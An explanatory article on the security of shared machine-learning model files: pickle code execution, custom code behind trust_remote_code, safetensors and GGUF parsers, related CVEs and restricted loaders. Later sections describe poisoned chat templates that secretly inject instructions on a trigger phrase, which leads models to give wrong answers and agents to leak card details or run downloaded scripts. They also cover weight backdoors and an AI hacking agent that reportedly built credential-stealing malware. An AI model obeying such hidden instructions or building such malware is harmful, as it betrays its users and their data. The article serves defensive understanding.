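Van Rossum and Tim Peters then removed all the checks in Python 2.3. They argued in *PEP 307* that the checks gave a false sense of security, because nobody had audited the code and known bugs made the checks easy to bypass. They thought people were better off knowing that a format is insecure than trusting it without a proper audit.

A general patch would be hard to make because legitimate files also need to call functions. If Python blocked all calls, ordinary PyTorch checkpoints would stop loading, since rebuilding a tensor requires a call. To block only harmful functions, Python's developers would need a complete list of them, covering every library a user might have. The developers also promise, in their notes on the opcodes, that the meaning of each opcode will never change, so that old pickles remain readable "forever". This promise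 helps anyone who wants to open an old checkpoint, but it also means that the developers can't simply retire the opcodes that attackers use.

Programmers can make an individual program safer by replacing the step that looks up each class or function a pickle requests. Python's documentation shows a loader that accepts five harmless built-in types and rejects every other request. Such a loader opens far fewer files, and each program's developers have to decide what to allow.

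PyTorch's maintainers were slow to restrict pickle loading by default. When Trail of Bits told them about the risks of sharing models in January 2021, they said they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. PyTorch made a restricted "weights-only" mode the default in version 2.6. Python's standard loader remains unrestricted, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described pickle files as a problem for machine learning.

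## Program code shipped beside the weights

Loading a pickle checkpoint runs code stored inside the weights file. A model folder can also contain ordinary Python files, which the loading software runs to build the model. Through these files, the folder's owner can run any program on the user's machine, even if all the weights are in safetensors.

### Why some models need their own code

The Transformers library has built-in code only for the architectures its developers have added. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a settings file was enough to describe early neural networks because they combined standard layers. Newer models often have parts that no existing setting describes, such as a new way of representing the order of words. If a model's developer didn't supply code for these parts, every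 user would have to write it.

Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* presents shipping code with the weights as a way to let anyone use a model that the Transformers library doesn't yet support. DeepSeek-R1 came with such code files. The library may add support later, but it may never do so for an obscure model. In *Is there no way I can use trust_remote_code=False?*, Calvinnncy97 asked how to load one model without running its code. The only answer was to propose adding the model to Transformers.

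### From the settings file to running code

When a user loads a model with custom code, Transformers works roughly as follows:

1. It downloads `config.json`, the settings file.
2. It finds an entry called `auto_map`, which names a Python file and the class in it that defines the model. As Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows, the entry can also name a repository, so the code may come from a different folder.
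3. It checks an option called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. Unless the user agrees to run the code, loading should stop here.
4. It downloads the named file, along with any other files in the folder that the first one imports.
5. It imports the file. Python runs the file's top-level statements at this point, and the library then uses the class to build the model.
6. It loads the weights into the model.

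Hostile code can therefore run at step 5, before the library has read any weights. It has the same permissions as the user, like code in a pickle file. The file can also define a working model, so loading finishes normally and the user notices nothing.

### How common custom code is

Siddiq and colleagues counted the folders with custom code on five hubs, including the Chinese hubs OpenCSG and ModelScope, and OpenMMLab, which publishes models for computer vision.

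| Hub | Share with custom code | Folders with custom code | All folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The count included any folder that had the tag "custom_code" or contained a Python file with one of several typical names, such as one starting with "modeling_". It also included every OpenMMLab folder, because that hub has its own loading library. A matching file doesn't prove that the model needs it, since the model's loading library may have added support for the architecture after the upload. The number of models that can't load without custom code is therefore probably somewhat lower than this count.

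The practice has still grown quickly. Users created fewer than 100 such folders a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, and 4,898 in April 2025.

The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the code. Many Python files in these folders never run during loading, so the researchers traced which ones could run and kept those, 67,009 of 128,487 files. They scanned these with three tools that detect risky programming and a fourth, YARA, that detects known signs of malware. The table gives the results for Hugging Face.

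| Tool | Folders flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements, a minor matter of style (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Use of the NumPy library inside PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | Signature of a 3D-graphics file format (83%) |

Most of these findings are weak evidence of danger. Siddiq and colleagues accept that the code that triggered the timing alerts may not be exploitable, and they found no clear evidence of embedded malware. Some of the folders could still have been harmful, because an attacker can write code that matches no known pattern.

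Some less common findings are more serious. Semgrep found 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code on Hugging Face and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as a program. Code shipped with safetensors weights can therefore still load a pickle. Bandit found 3,803 places where the code downloads something else from Hugging Face unsafely, typically without specifying a revision.

None of the five hubs isolates custom code while it runs. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution, and Hugging Face was the only hub with documented automatic scanning as of October 2025.

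### What developers say about the option

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions and proposed code changes about `trust_remote_code` or PyTorch Hub's equivalent. Many of the complaints were practical. Some tools didn't pass the option on to the loader, some hosting services didn't allow custom code, and new versions of Transformers broke code written for old ones. Developers who wanted to avoid the option sometimes copied a folder and edited its files by hand.

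Other developers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Many thought the option only let the library read descriptive information about the model. Others confused it with choosing a revision and believed that doing one automatically did the other. These discussions show that some people turn the option on without knowing it runs code, but they can't show how common such mistakes are among all users, because people mostly post when something has gone wrong.

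### Code that ran without consent

In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that let repository code run without the user's consent. In July, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described a group of these flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators, which has about 7 million downloads a month.

Diffusers checked for consent while downloading a folder but loaded the code in a later step. An attacker could get past the check by making custom code visible only to the later step. There were several ways to do this:

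- The two steps worked out the name of the code file differently, so the check missed a file with a particular name.
- The library fetched the settings first and the other files in a second request. If the owner changed the folder in between, the user got code that the check had never seen. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, but an attacker who repeatedly changed a popular folder and changed it back could catch some of its users.
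- If the user's program took its custom code from a second folder, the check still looked at the first one.
- If the model was already on the user's own disk, the check didn't run at all.

The last of these is a particular problem for people who keep old models, because a researcher could have opened an archived copy with the option off and still run whatever code it contained. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the fix moved the check to where the library loads the code.

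Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in Transformers that could be exploited even if the model's folder contained no Python files. The library copied every field in `config.json` into its own settings, including private ones that only the library was supposed to set. One private setting specified the routine for attention, a central calculation in language models. If its value was the name of another repository, the library downloaded and ran that repository's code without asking the user.

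Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions in the six months before the fix. Probably far fewer machines were at risk, because the attack also required an optional package, `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that the machines with `kernels` included some of the most valuable targets, such as company servers with cloud passwords.

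In a third case, the user's explicit refusal to run remote code had no effect. GCVE's record *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), published on 3 June, concerns LightGlue, a type of model that matches points between images. When Transformers loaded such a model, it used the `trust_remote_code` value in the downloaded `config.json` instead of the user's, so whoever made the file could authorize that code.

The table lists the flaws by CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw.

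| Flaw | Affected versions | When it applied | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Ordinary loading from the hub | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | First download, with no revision specified | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Code from a second folder, or a model on the user's disk | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | `kernels` also installed | 5.3.0 |
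| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers before 5.5.0 | LightGlue models | 5.5.0 |

GCVE's entry *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change in 4.56.0, so its narrower range is probably right.

Hugging Face fixed that flaw ten days after Pluto Security reported it. But the release notes mentioned only "a security vulnerability" among other fixes, and the public CVE record appeared 81 days later. At that point, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

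Zaban and Shani reported another flaw in Transformers that allowed the code to change after the user had agreed to run it. Some loading routines looked up the newest revision a second time before fetching the Python file. The library printed a warning if the file was new, but ran it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, though Zaban and Shani don't name a version that fixes it.

Upgrading is the obvious response to these flaws, but it can make old work harder to repeat. If a folder's code runs only with Transformers 4.57, running it means installing a version with known flaws. Leaving out `kernels` avoids one of them, and working on an isolated machine can limit the damage from the others.

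### Malicious folders published by an AI agent

In November 2026, an AI agent used this route to try to steal passwords. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the security company JFrog's investigation. On 24 November, what looked like an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.2 appeared under a new Hugging Face account. The `auto_map` entry in the model's settings file pointed to Python code that collected passwords and access keys from the user's machine and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face.

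The folder's pickle files and chat template could also run hostile code, but current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block both by default. The Python files would still run for anyone who turned on `trust_remote_code`.

The code first ran on the machine that uploaded it, 14 seconds after the upload. It published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key and a database password. From these secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing ARTEX.

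Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. This folder contained no weights, so a scanner for dangerous pickle files had nothing to detect, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The folder's code searched for settings that seemed to belong to one system for running models.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Most of the 13 were tests or storage for stolen data. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much harm such attacks do, but better evidence that an automated system can produce and revise them within hours and that a folder can be dangerous without a weights file.

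### How much protection consent gives

Siddiq and colleagues found no custom code in more than 98% of the folders on Hugging Face, so most users can leave the consent option off without losing much. With an up-to-date library, leaving it off would also have stopped the Python code in the November attack.

The option gives much less protection to someone who turns it on. To give meaningful consent, a user would have to read the file named in `auto_map`, every file it imports, and anything the code downloads when it runs, and also check which outside packages it needs. The files that could run in the study averaged only about one and a half per folder, but a single modelling file can exceed a thousand lines, and a harmful line could be anywhere in it. Few people who just want to try a model are likely to check all of this.

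Many users probably rely on a model's reputation instead. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean that anyone has checked their code. Popularity can also mislead. Pluto Security cites a repository that contained password-stealing software and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Users had to start the harmful program themselves, so there were probably far fewer victims than downloads.

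Pinning a model, which means requesting it by its commit identifier, keeps a review of its code valid for longer. Without pinning, a user may load code that the owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, changed after the review. Hugging Face recommends pinning custom models for this reason. In diffusers, pinning also prevents the code from changing in the short time between the check and the download, because both requests return the same revision. Pinning helps researchers too, by fixing the code that defines the model along with the weights.

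Pinning a revision doesn't replace reviewing it, because if the code was hostile from the start, pinning preserves the hostile version. Pinning also covers only the repository the user named. If `auto_map` points to code in another repository, the user has to pin that code separately with the `code_revision` option. Files that the code downloads may still change, as with the thousands of downloads that Bandit flagged.

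Neither consent nor pinning limits what the code can do once it runs, so Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated environment with no passwords and no outgoing network access. A server that fetches models from Hugging Face can't block the site completely, and the November attack sent stolen data there. ThreatRoundup advises letting such servers download from the site but not upload to it.

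## Data-only formats and the risks they leave

Hugging Face released safetensors, a data-only format, in September 2022 to remove the danger of pickle. GGUF, released in August 2023, stores weights in a similar way but also contains much more.

### A complete safetensors file

According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a safetensors file begins with an 8-byte number that gives the length of the JSON description that follows. The rest of the file is the weights. The table shows a complete file with one tensor, a two-by-two grid of weights named "w".

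| Position | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1–8 | `38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | 56, the length of the description |
| Bytes 9–64 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` | One tensor, with its type, shape and position |
| Bytes 65–72 | `00 3C 00 40 00 42 00 BC` | The weights 1, 2, 3 and −1 |

The first and last rows show bytes in hexadecimal, where 38 means 56. "F16" means each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the four weights take eight bytes. The offsets show that the tensor starts at byte 0 and stops just before byte 8, counting from the end of the description. A real model's file has the same structure, usually with hundreds of tensors in the description and gigabytes of weights after it.

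The library's source code, *tensor.rs* on docs.rs, makes the following checks before it gives the user's program any weights.

| Check | In the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The file has at least 8 bytes | 72 | Reading a length that isn't there |
| The description is no longer than 100 million bytes | 56 | A huge description that uses up the machine's memory |
| The description ends inside the file | 8 + 56 = 64 | Reading past the end of the file |
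| The description is valid JSON of the expected form | One tensor with a type, shape and position | Malformed or unexpected entries |
| Each tensor starts exactly where the one before it ended | Starts at 0 | Hidden data between tensors, and overlaps that make a small file fill a large memory |
| The size calculation doesn't overflow | 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 bits | A huge tensor that appears small |
| The calculated size matches the offsets | 64 bits = 8 bytes | Reading bytes that belong to another tensor |
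| The last tensor ends where the file ends | 8 + 56 + 8 = 72 | Extra data at the end, and incomplete downloads |

The loader doesn't check the weights themselves, so a file may contain infinities or NaN (not-a-number) values. The description may also include free text, such as a note about the model, which the loader treats only as text.

Because the description gives every tensor's position, a program can load just the tensors it needs. Hugging Face reports that BLOOM, a large language model, took 45 seconds to load onto eight GPUs from safetensors, compared with 10 minutes from ordinary PyTorch files.

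### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, together with EleutherAI and Stability AI, ordered an outside security audit of the safetensors library. Two consultants from Trail of Bits did the work from 20 to 24 March 2023. The results allowed all three organizations to move towards making safetensors their default format, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

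*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems. It rates none as high severity, three as medium, three as low, three as informational and one as undetermined. None of them lets a safetensors file run code when loaded.

The most notable problem was that the loader did not compare the tensors' positions with the size of the file, so anyone could add data to the end and the file would still load. An attacker could use this to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once, so that one program would read a harmless safetensors model and another would read a malicious Keras model. To demonstrate the technique, the auditors made the PDF of their report double as a ZIP archive with four such files inside.

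Two researchers could also load different weights from the same file, even if they both checked its hash, because JSON's rules don't specify what a program should do when a name appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular Go reader keeps the first.

The problem of undetermined severity was in a script that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. The script loaded the old pickle file without restrictions, so a hostile checkpoint could run its code during the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation.

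By 26 April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. In particular, the loader now refuses files with extra data at the end. The library still accepts empty tensors, the tenth problem, because PyTorch produces models that contain them. Hugging Face did not adopt the auditors' broader suggestions to add a signature and version number to the format and to replace JSON with a stricter binary description.

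The audit is good evidence for the format's design but more limited evidence for the software that reads it. It covered one version of one library in two person-weeks, and other programs have their own safetensors readers. The auditors rated the library's arithmetic and input handling as weak before the fixes, and its memory safety as strong. The core of the library is written in Rust, which normally stops a program when it tries to read outside a block of memory, so the flaws they found were more likely to cause crashes than to give an attacker control.

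Hugging Face moved the safetensors library to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2026, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The format's upkeep therefore depends less on what happens to Hugging Face under a new owner.

### What GGUF carries

Safetensors leaves the settings, tokenizer and chat template in separate files, while GGUF puts them in the same file as the weights. A program such as llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, therefore needs only one download. Debian's *GGUF*, a packaged copy of the specification, lists fast loading and completeness among the format's aims. Documentation on Mintlify describes the layout.

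| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", the format's version (currently 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named values, including the architecture's settings, the tokenizer and usually a chat template |
| Tensor table | Each tensor's name, shape, type and position |
| Padding | Unused bytes that make the weights start at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets another value |
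| Tensor data | The weights, often quantised |

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantised models there. Developers typically release only full-precision weights and leave the conversion to volunteers, so users of a GGUF file usually have to trust both the developer and the person who converted it.

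GGUF keeps the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file, which makes a model easier to preserve because nobody can save the weights and forget the tokenizer. But whoever converts the model can also change the chat template, and few users will open a file of several gigabytes to read the template. Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and inference software runs them every time it prepares a conversation for the model. Although the weights are only data, a GGUF file therefore usually contains code too.

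### Formats that also describe the computation

ONNX and TensorFlow SavedModel files store the weights along with a graph of operations, such as "multiply these two tensors, then add this one", so users don't need the developer's code for the architecture. This is useful for an old model whose code no longer works, but it means the user's software runs a computation that the file's maker chose.

How much harm the graph can do depends on the operations available. Digregorio and colleagues explain that an ONNX graph can use only a limited set of predefined machine-learning operations. Some models therefore can't be converted to ONNX, and the tool that exports scikit-learn models to the format doesn't support many scikit-learn model types. TensorFlow is less restrictive, and Digregorio and colleagues cite research showing that its functions can be misused to access files and the network while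 a model is running.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) lists both ONNX and pickle among the formats that let an attacker insert code. This seems too broad, since ONNX has no general way to name and call a Python function. Kellas and colleagues note that some ONNX and SavedModel operations could be abused in specific settings, but they knew of no real attacks that used them.

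Keras archives describe the model in JSON, but the description may include a "Lambda" layer, which can hold compiled Python code. Keras has a safe mode that blocks such layers from untrusted files. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws, all allowing arbitrary code execution, in frameworks and hubs promoted as secure. These included the first officially recognised flaws in Keras's safe mode.

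### What "safe" can mean

Calling a data-only file safe can mean that loading it runs no code by design, that the software reading it has no memory errors, or that the model behaves well. One of these can be true when another is false.

Safetensors is designed so that loading a file cannot run code, but GGUF offers the same protection only if the software restricts what a file's chat template can do. In May 2024, a security researcher disclosed that llama-cpp-python, which provides Python bindings for llama.cpp, ran chat templates without restrictions, so a template could run any code on the user's machine. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72 by limiting what templates can do.

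### Memory errors in GGUF parsers

A parser is the part of a program that reads a file and works out what it contains. Even if a format stores only data, a mistake in the parser can let an attacker use a malformed file to take control of the program.

Several recent flaws in llama.cpp involve integer overflow. A program stores a size in a fixed number of bits, and a result too big to fit wraps round to a smaller number, as a car's mileage counter returns to zero. With 64 bits, a tensor that needed 2⁶⁴ + 4,194,304 bytes would appear to need only 4,194,304 (about 4 megabytes). If the program allocates only that much memory but handles the tensor at its stated size, it can overwrite adjacent memory, and an attacker who controls what is written there may be able to run code.

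*CVE-2025-53630*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an overflow in the function that opens GGUF files. The overflow could make llama.cpp read and write outside the memory it had set aside. According to the NVD's *CVE-2026-27940*, the fix missed some places, and a similar overflow in the same source file still let an attacker write at least 528 bytes past the end of a memory block until build b8146 fixed it.

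A third flaw could cause a tensor's size to be calculated as 4 megabytes instead of exabytes. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes remote code execution as possible and lists b7824 as the first safe build. In May 2026, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed further flaws in the C++ parser and in a Python one. For example, the C++ parser set no upper limit on the number that controls the padding before the weights, so a very large value could cause another overflow.

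The safetensors audit had found the same kind of mistake three years earlier, so a simple format doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic. The consequences were worse in llama.cpp because C++ doesn't normally stop a program that writes outside its memory. GGUF parsers also read more, including many types of metadata.

These flaws are still a smaller problem than pickle, because developers can fix a parser without changing the format. Updating llama.cpp protects users against the flaws its developers have fixed, but repeating an old experiment may require a version that still has them, as with Transformers.

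### Poisoned chat templates

A file can load without any error or intrusion and still produce a model that works against its user. Fogel and colleagues showed this by changing only the chat template in GGUF files. Their template checks the user's latest message for a trigger, a phrase that people in the target group are likely to type anyway. For a conversation *m*, the text that reaches the model is:

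- hidden instruction + original(*m*), if the latest message contains the trigger
- original(*m*), if it doesn't

The hidden instruction goes at the start of the text, in the position reserved for the system operator's instructions. Models are trained to prioritize instructions in that position. The user never sees the added text, and a filter that checks only the user's message will miss it.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions per condition. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of questions correctly on average. Using only the trigger or only the altered template changed this by less than 2 percentage points. Using both reduced it to 14.8%.

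The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model gave the correct answer, a priest, under normal conditions, but said a doctor when the hidden instruction was active. A researcher who used such a file might get normal results on most tests and badly wrong ones on any test whose wording contained the trigger.

In other tests, the template made models add a web address chosen by the attacker to their answers. They did so in about 90% of cases when the address was visible and 81% when it was hidden in the answer's formatting. Results from three models differed by less than 5% on average across four programs used to run them, so changing the program is no defence.

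Fogel and colleagues also tested altered templates on AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The rate was lower for Qwen3-8B because it often kept working on the user's task or ran out of space while still reasoning, not because it refused.

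One defence did reduce the attack's success on a second set of tasks, from 83% to 36% for Mistral-8B, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task. A simpler precaution is to compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the developer published. This works well for someone who wants the original model but is less practical for a hub, because many people change templates for legitimate reasons and the check would flag every change. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the poisoned files, and neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models, had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote.

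*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that sort text into categories. The method also applies to safetensors, because a folder with safetensors weights usually has a chat template in a separate file. An attacker can edit that file without changing the weights file or its hash, whereas any edit to the template in a GGUF file changes the hash of the whole file. A researcher who uses safetensors therefore needs to record a hash for the template too, or the commit identifier of the whole folder.

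### Altered weights

An attacker can also change the weights. In the 72-byte example, replacing the byte `42` with `C2` turns the weight 3 into −3. The file is still 72 bytes long and passes every check in the loader, because no rule can determine a weight's correct value.

In a real model, such changes can be deliberate and precise. Fogel and colleagues review earlier work that gave models hidden behaviours, some of them dormant until triggered, through poisoned training data, further training or direct changes to the weights. The Sleepy Pickle attack on GPT-2-XL needed a pickle file only to deliver its changes to the weights. An attacker could make similar changes in advance and publish the altered model as safetensors.

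Altered weights are harder to recognise than an altered template, because a person can read a template but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading billions of numbers. Comparing hashes can reveal an altered copy, but not a change that the original developer made.

Weights can also hide data that has nothing to do with the model. Changing the last binary digit of a weight barely changes its value, so someone could use those digits to store a file. A model with 7 billion weights has room for 875 megabytes at one bit per weight. The hidden file can't run by itself because the loader treats it as numbers, so an attacker needs another program to extract and run it.

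### Malicious GGUF models in November 2026

Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November 2026.

The larger campaign, Mir2k, used two models that had no safeguards. The uploader had appended a Windows remote-control program to each file, after the last tensor. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the tensor table, so the extra data had no effect on the model and caused no warning. On 26 November, the uploader changed the chat templates to make the models begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

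The other uploader's templates targeted AI agents. When a trigger phrase appeared, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. The attack required an agent with permission to run commands.

The evidence doesn't support the figure of more than 2,400 "victims" in Düzgün's headline. That figure counts downloads, not people, and running the model wasn't enough to infect a machine, because a user or an agent also had to run the command. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k file before 26 November got the hidden program without the template containing the instruction to start it.

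Five models is about one in 650,000 repositories, but a scan can count only what it can detect, and this one would probably have missed a model with subtly altered weights. The case shows that attackers have moved from pickle to a format that many people consider safe, and that an apparently harmless folder can become dangerous after an update. Pinning the earlier revision would have kept out the new template but not the hidden program.

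Safetensors would have rejected files with a program added at the end because of the fix that followed the 2023 audit. The format would not have stopped the changes to the templates.

### How much of the hub still uses pickle

Two counts of popular models on Hugging Face differ widely on how common pickle is. Kellas and colleagues, who built the restricted loader PickleBall, found pickle in 44.9% of repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues, who built the scanner DITTO, found it in 9.3% of repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026.

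| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 16,661, of any age | 10,023, all created within one year |
| Popularity required | At least 1,000 downloads a month | More than 1,000 downloads a month |
| Share containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% (929 repositories) |
| How they identified pickle | File extensions | Hugging Face's scan results, with further tests of files that had none |

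The 45% and 9% figures for pickle use cover different sets of models, so they don't show that its use fell by that much in a year. The March 2025 count covers the whole stock of popular models, including many from before safetensors existed, while the later count covers only new arrivals. Old repositories stay on the hub unless someone deletes them, so the stock changes much more slowly than the flow of new models.

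A rough calculation shows how slowly the share of repositories containing pickle is falling. About 7,480 repositories in the first count contained pickle, as did 929 of the 10,023 newer ones. Together, that is about 8,410 out of 26,684, or 32%. This estimate assumes that every older repository kept its files and stayed popular, and it leaves out models created between the two counts.

The methods differ too. A file extension doesn't prove that a file contains pickle. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 suspected files that had no scan result and found that 580 didn't need pickle, so the earlier figure may be somewhat too high. Even so, most new popular models no longer use pickle, though people who want to repeat older work will still encounter it. Of the 100 most downloaded models in March 2025, 29 were available only as pickle.

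Large companies still release new pickle files. Qin and colleagues found them in repositories from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, and the most popular one, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### Why developers switch

Developers have adopted safetensors partly because Hugging Face made it easy. The company offers a tool that converts a PyTorch checkpoint and sends the result to the repository's owner as a proposed change. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and had changed in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% were accepted proposals from the tool.

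Owners were probably less willing to convert than this sample suggests. Accepting a proposal counts as a change, so a neglected repository could enter the sample because its owner had just converted it. The tool also made 131 conversions on one day in March 2024, which looks more like a batch job than many separate decisions.

A wider look at the tool's proposals, across 35,094 repositories, found much less uptake. Owners had accepted only 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, and was 93% for proposals made by Hugging Face staff. Open proposals don't necessarily mean that owners distrust the format, because anyone can request a conversion of any public model, and its owner may have stopped paying attention years ago.

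The researchers also read 418 discussions on three sites to learn what developers thought of safetensors. Some worried about pickle's security, but others cared more about speed. One developer wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in faster loading. The format's success is therefore only weak evidence that developers understand the risk of pickle.

Some developers hesitated because converted models had crashed, failed to load or given worse results. Casey and colleagues think this may threaten the format's reliability, but they did not test whether the weights had changed. A faulty conversion seems a more likely cause than the format itself, which stores the numbers exactly. For example, safetensors and PyTorch differ in how they handle tensors that share memory, and a conversion tool has to allow for this.

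Of the repositories that adopted safetensors, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files. This helps researchers who need the original file to check an earlier result, but a program that requests the old file by name will still load the pickle.

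## Loaders that allow only approved operations

Someone who has to open a pickle checkpoint can use a restricted loader, which runs the file's instructions but refuses any operation that isn't on an allow-list of approved operations. Most scanners instead use a deny-list, which names operations known to be dangerous and lets everything else through.

Leaving a dangerous function off a deny-list lets hostile code run, while leaving a harmless one off an allow-list only stops a legitimate model from loading. An allow-list is also easier to write than a complete deny-list, because an ordinary weights file needs only a few functions. Its main drawback is that repeated errors give people a reason to switch the loader off.

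### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch introduced its restricted loader, the weights-only mode, in version 1.13 in late 2022. According to PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, the first version accepted numbers, text, true-or-false values, lists and tables, along with tensors and a few related PyTorch types. Loading a checkpoint in this mode works roughly as follows:

1. PyTorch runs `data.pkl` on its own version of the pickle machine instead of Python's.
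2. Opcodes that only create or arrange plain data work as usual.
3. When an opcode asks for a class or function by name, the loader looks for that name on its list and never imports anything new. If the name isn't there, loading stops with an error.
4. When an opcode calls a function or restores an object's saved state, the loader checks that the function or type is an approved one.
5. The user's program receives a table of named tensors and puts them into a model whose code the user has obtained separately.

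Given the earlier example file that prints "Hello", this loader would stop at the first opcode, because `print` isn't on the list.

Some harmless checkpoints also contain other objects, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy. Loading them fails with an error message that names the unapproved class or function and lists two options. The user can turn the mode off, which brings back all the risks of pickle, or add the name to the approved list, either for the rest of the program or for one block of code. PyTorch also provides a function that lists the unapproved names in a file without loading it, but it can miss types that the file builds while loading.

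PyTorch advises users to add a name to the approved list only if they trust the class or function. This is hard to judge because the file also supplies the arguments, and a function that is harmless in normal use may be dangerous with other arguments. If a user approves each name as the error appears, the file's maker in effect decides what goes on the list.

The mode was optional for more than two years. In version 2.4, PyTorch began warning about a change, and it made the mode the default in version 2.6, which Weekly Project News dates to 29 January 2025. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, cites an attack by an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, who had disrupted training on a large cluster, partly by putting hostile code into checkpoints.

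### Flaws in weights-only mode

Before version 2.6, a file could run commands even with the restricted mode on. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists the flaw as affecting version 2.5.1 and earlier and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, trace it to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that can store a model's computation as well as its weights. They found several flaws in the engine that handles TorchScript files, which the restricted mode still accepted. The allow-list didn't block these attacks because it controls pickle instructions.

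PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, so everyone who has the mode on by default also has the fix. The flaw mattered most to users of older versions who had turned the mode on themselves because the documentation described it as safe.

The restricted pickle loader itself later proved to have a flaw. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, a file could apply an instruction meant for tables to other kinds of object. The loader also didn't check that each block of numbers was the size the file declared, as safetensors does for every tensor. A malicious file could use these mistakes to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-24747, but in June 2026 Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed the PyTorch packages in two releases of that operating system as vulnerable.

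Cherny (2026) describes a similar size mismatch in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*. Cherny reported it in December 2025, and PyTorch's security team closed the report a month later as out of scope. It may be the same flaw that version 2.10.0 fixed, since Cherny gives no separate CVE number for it.

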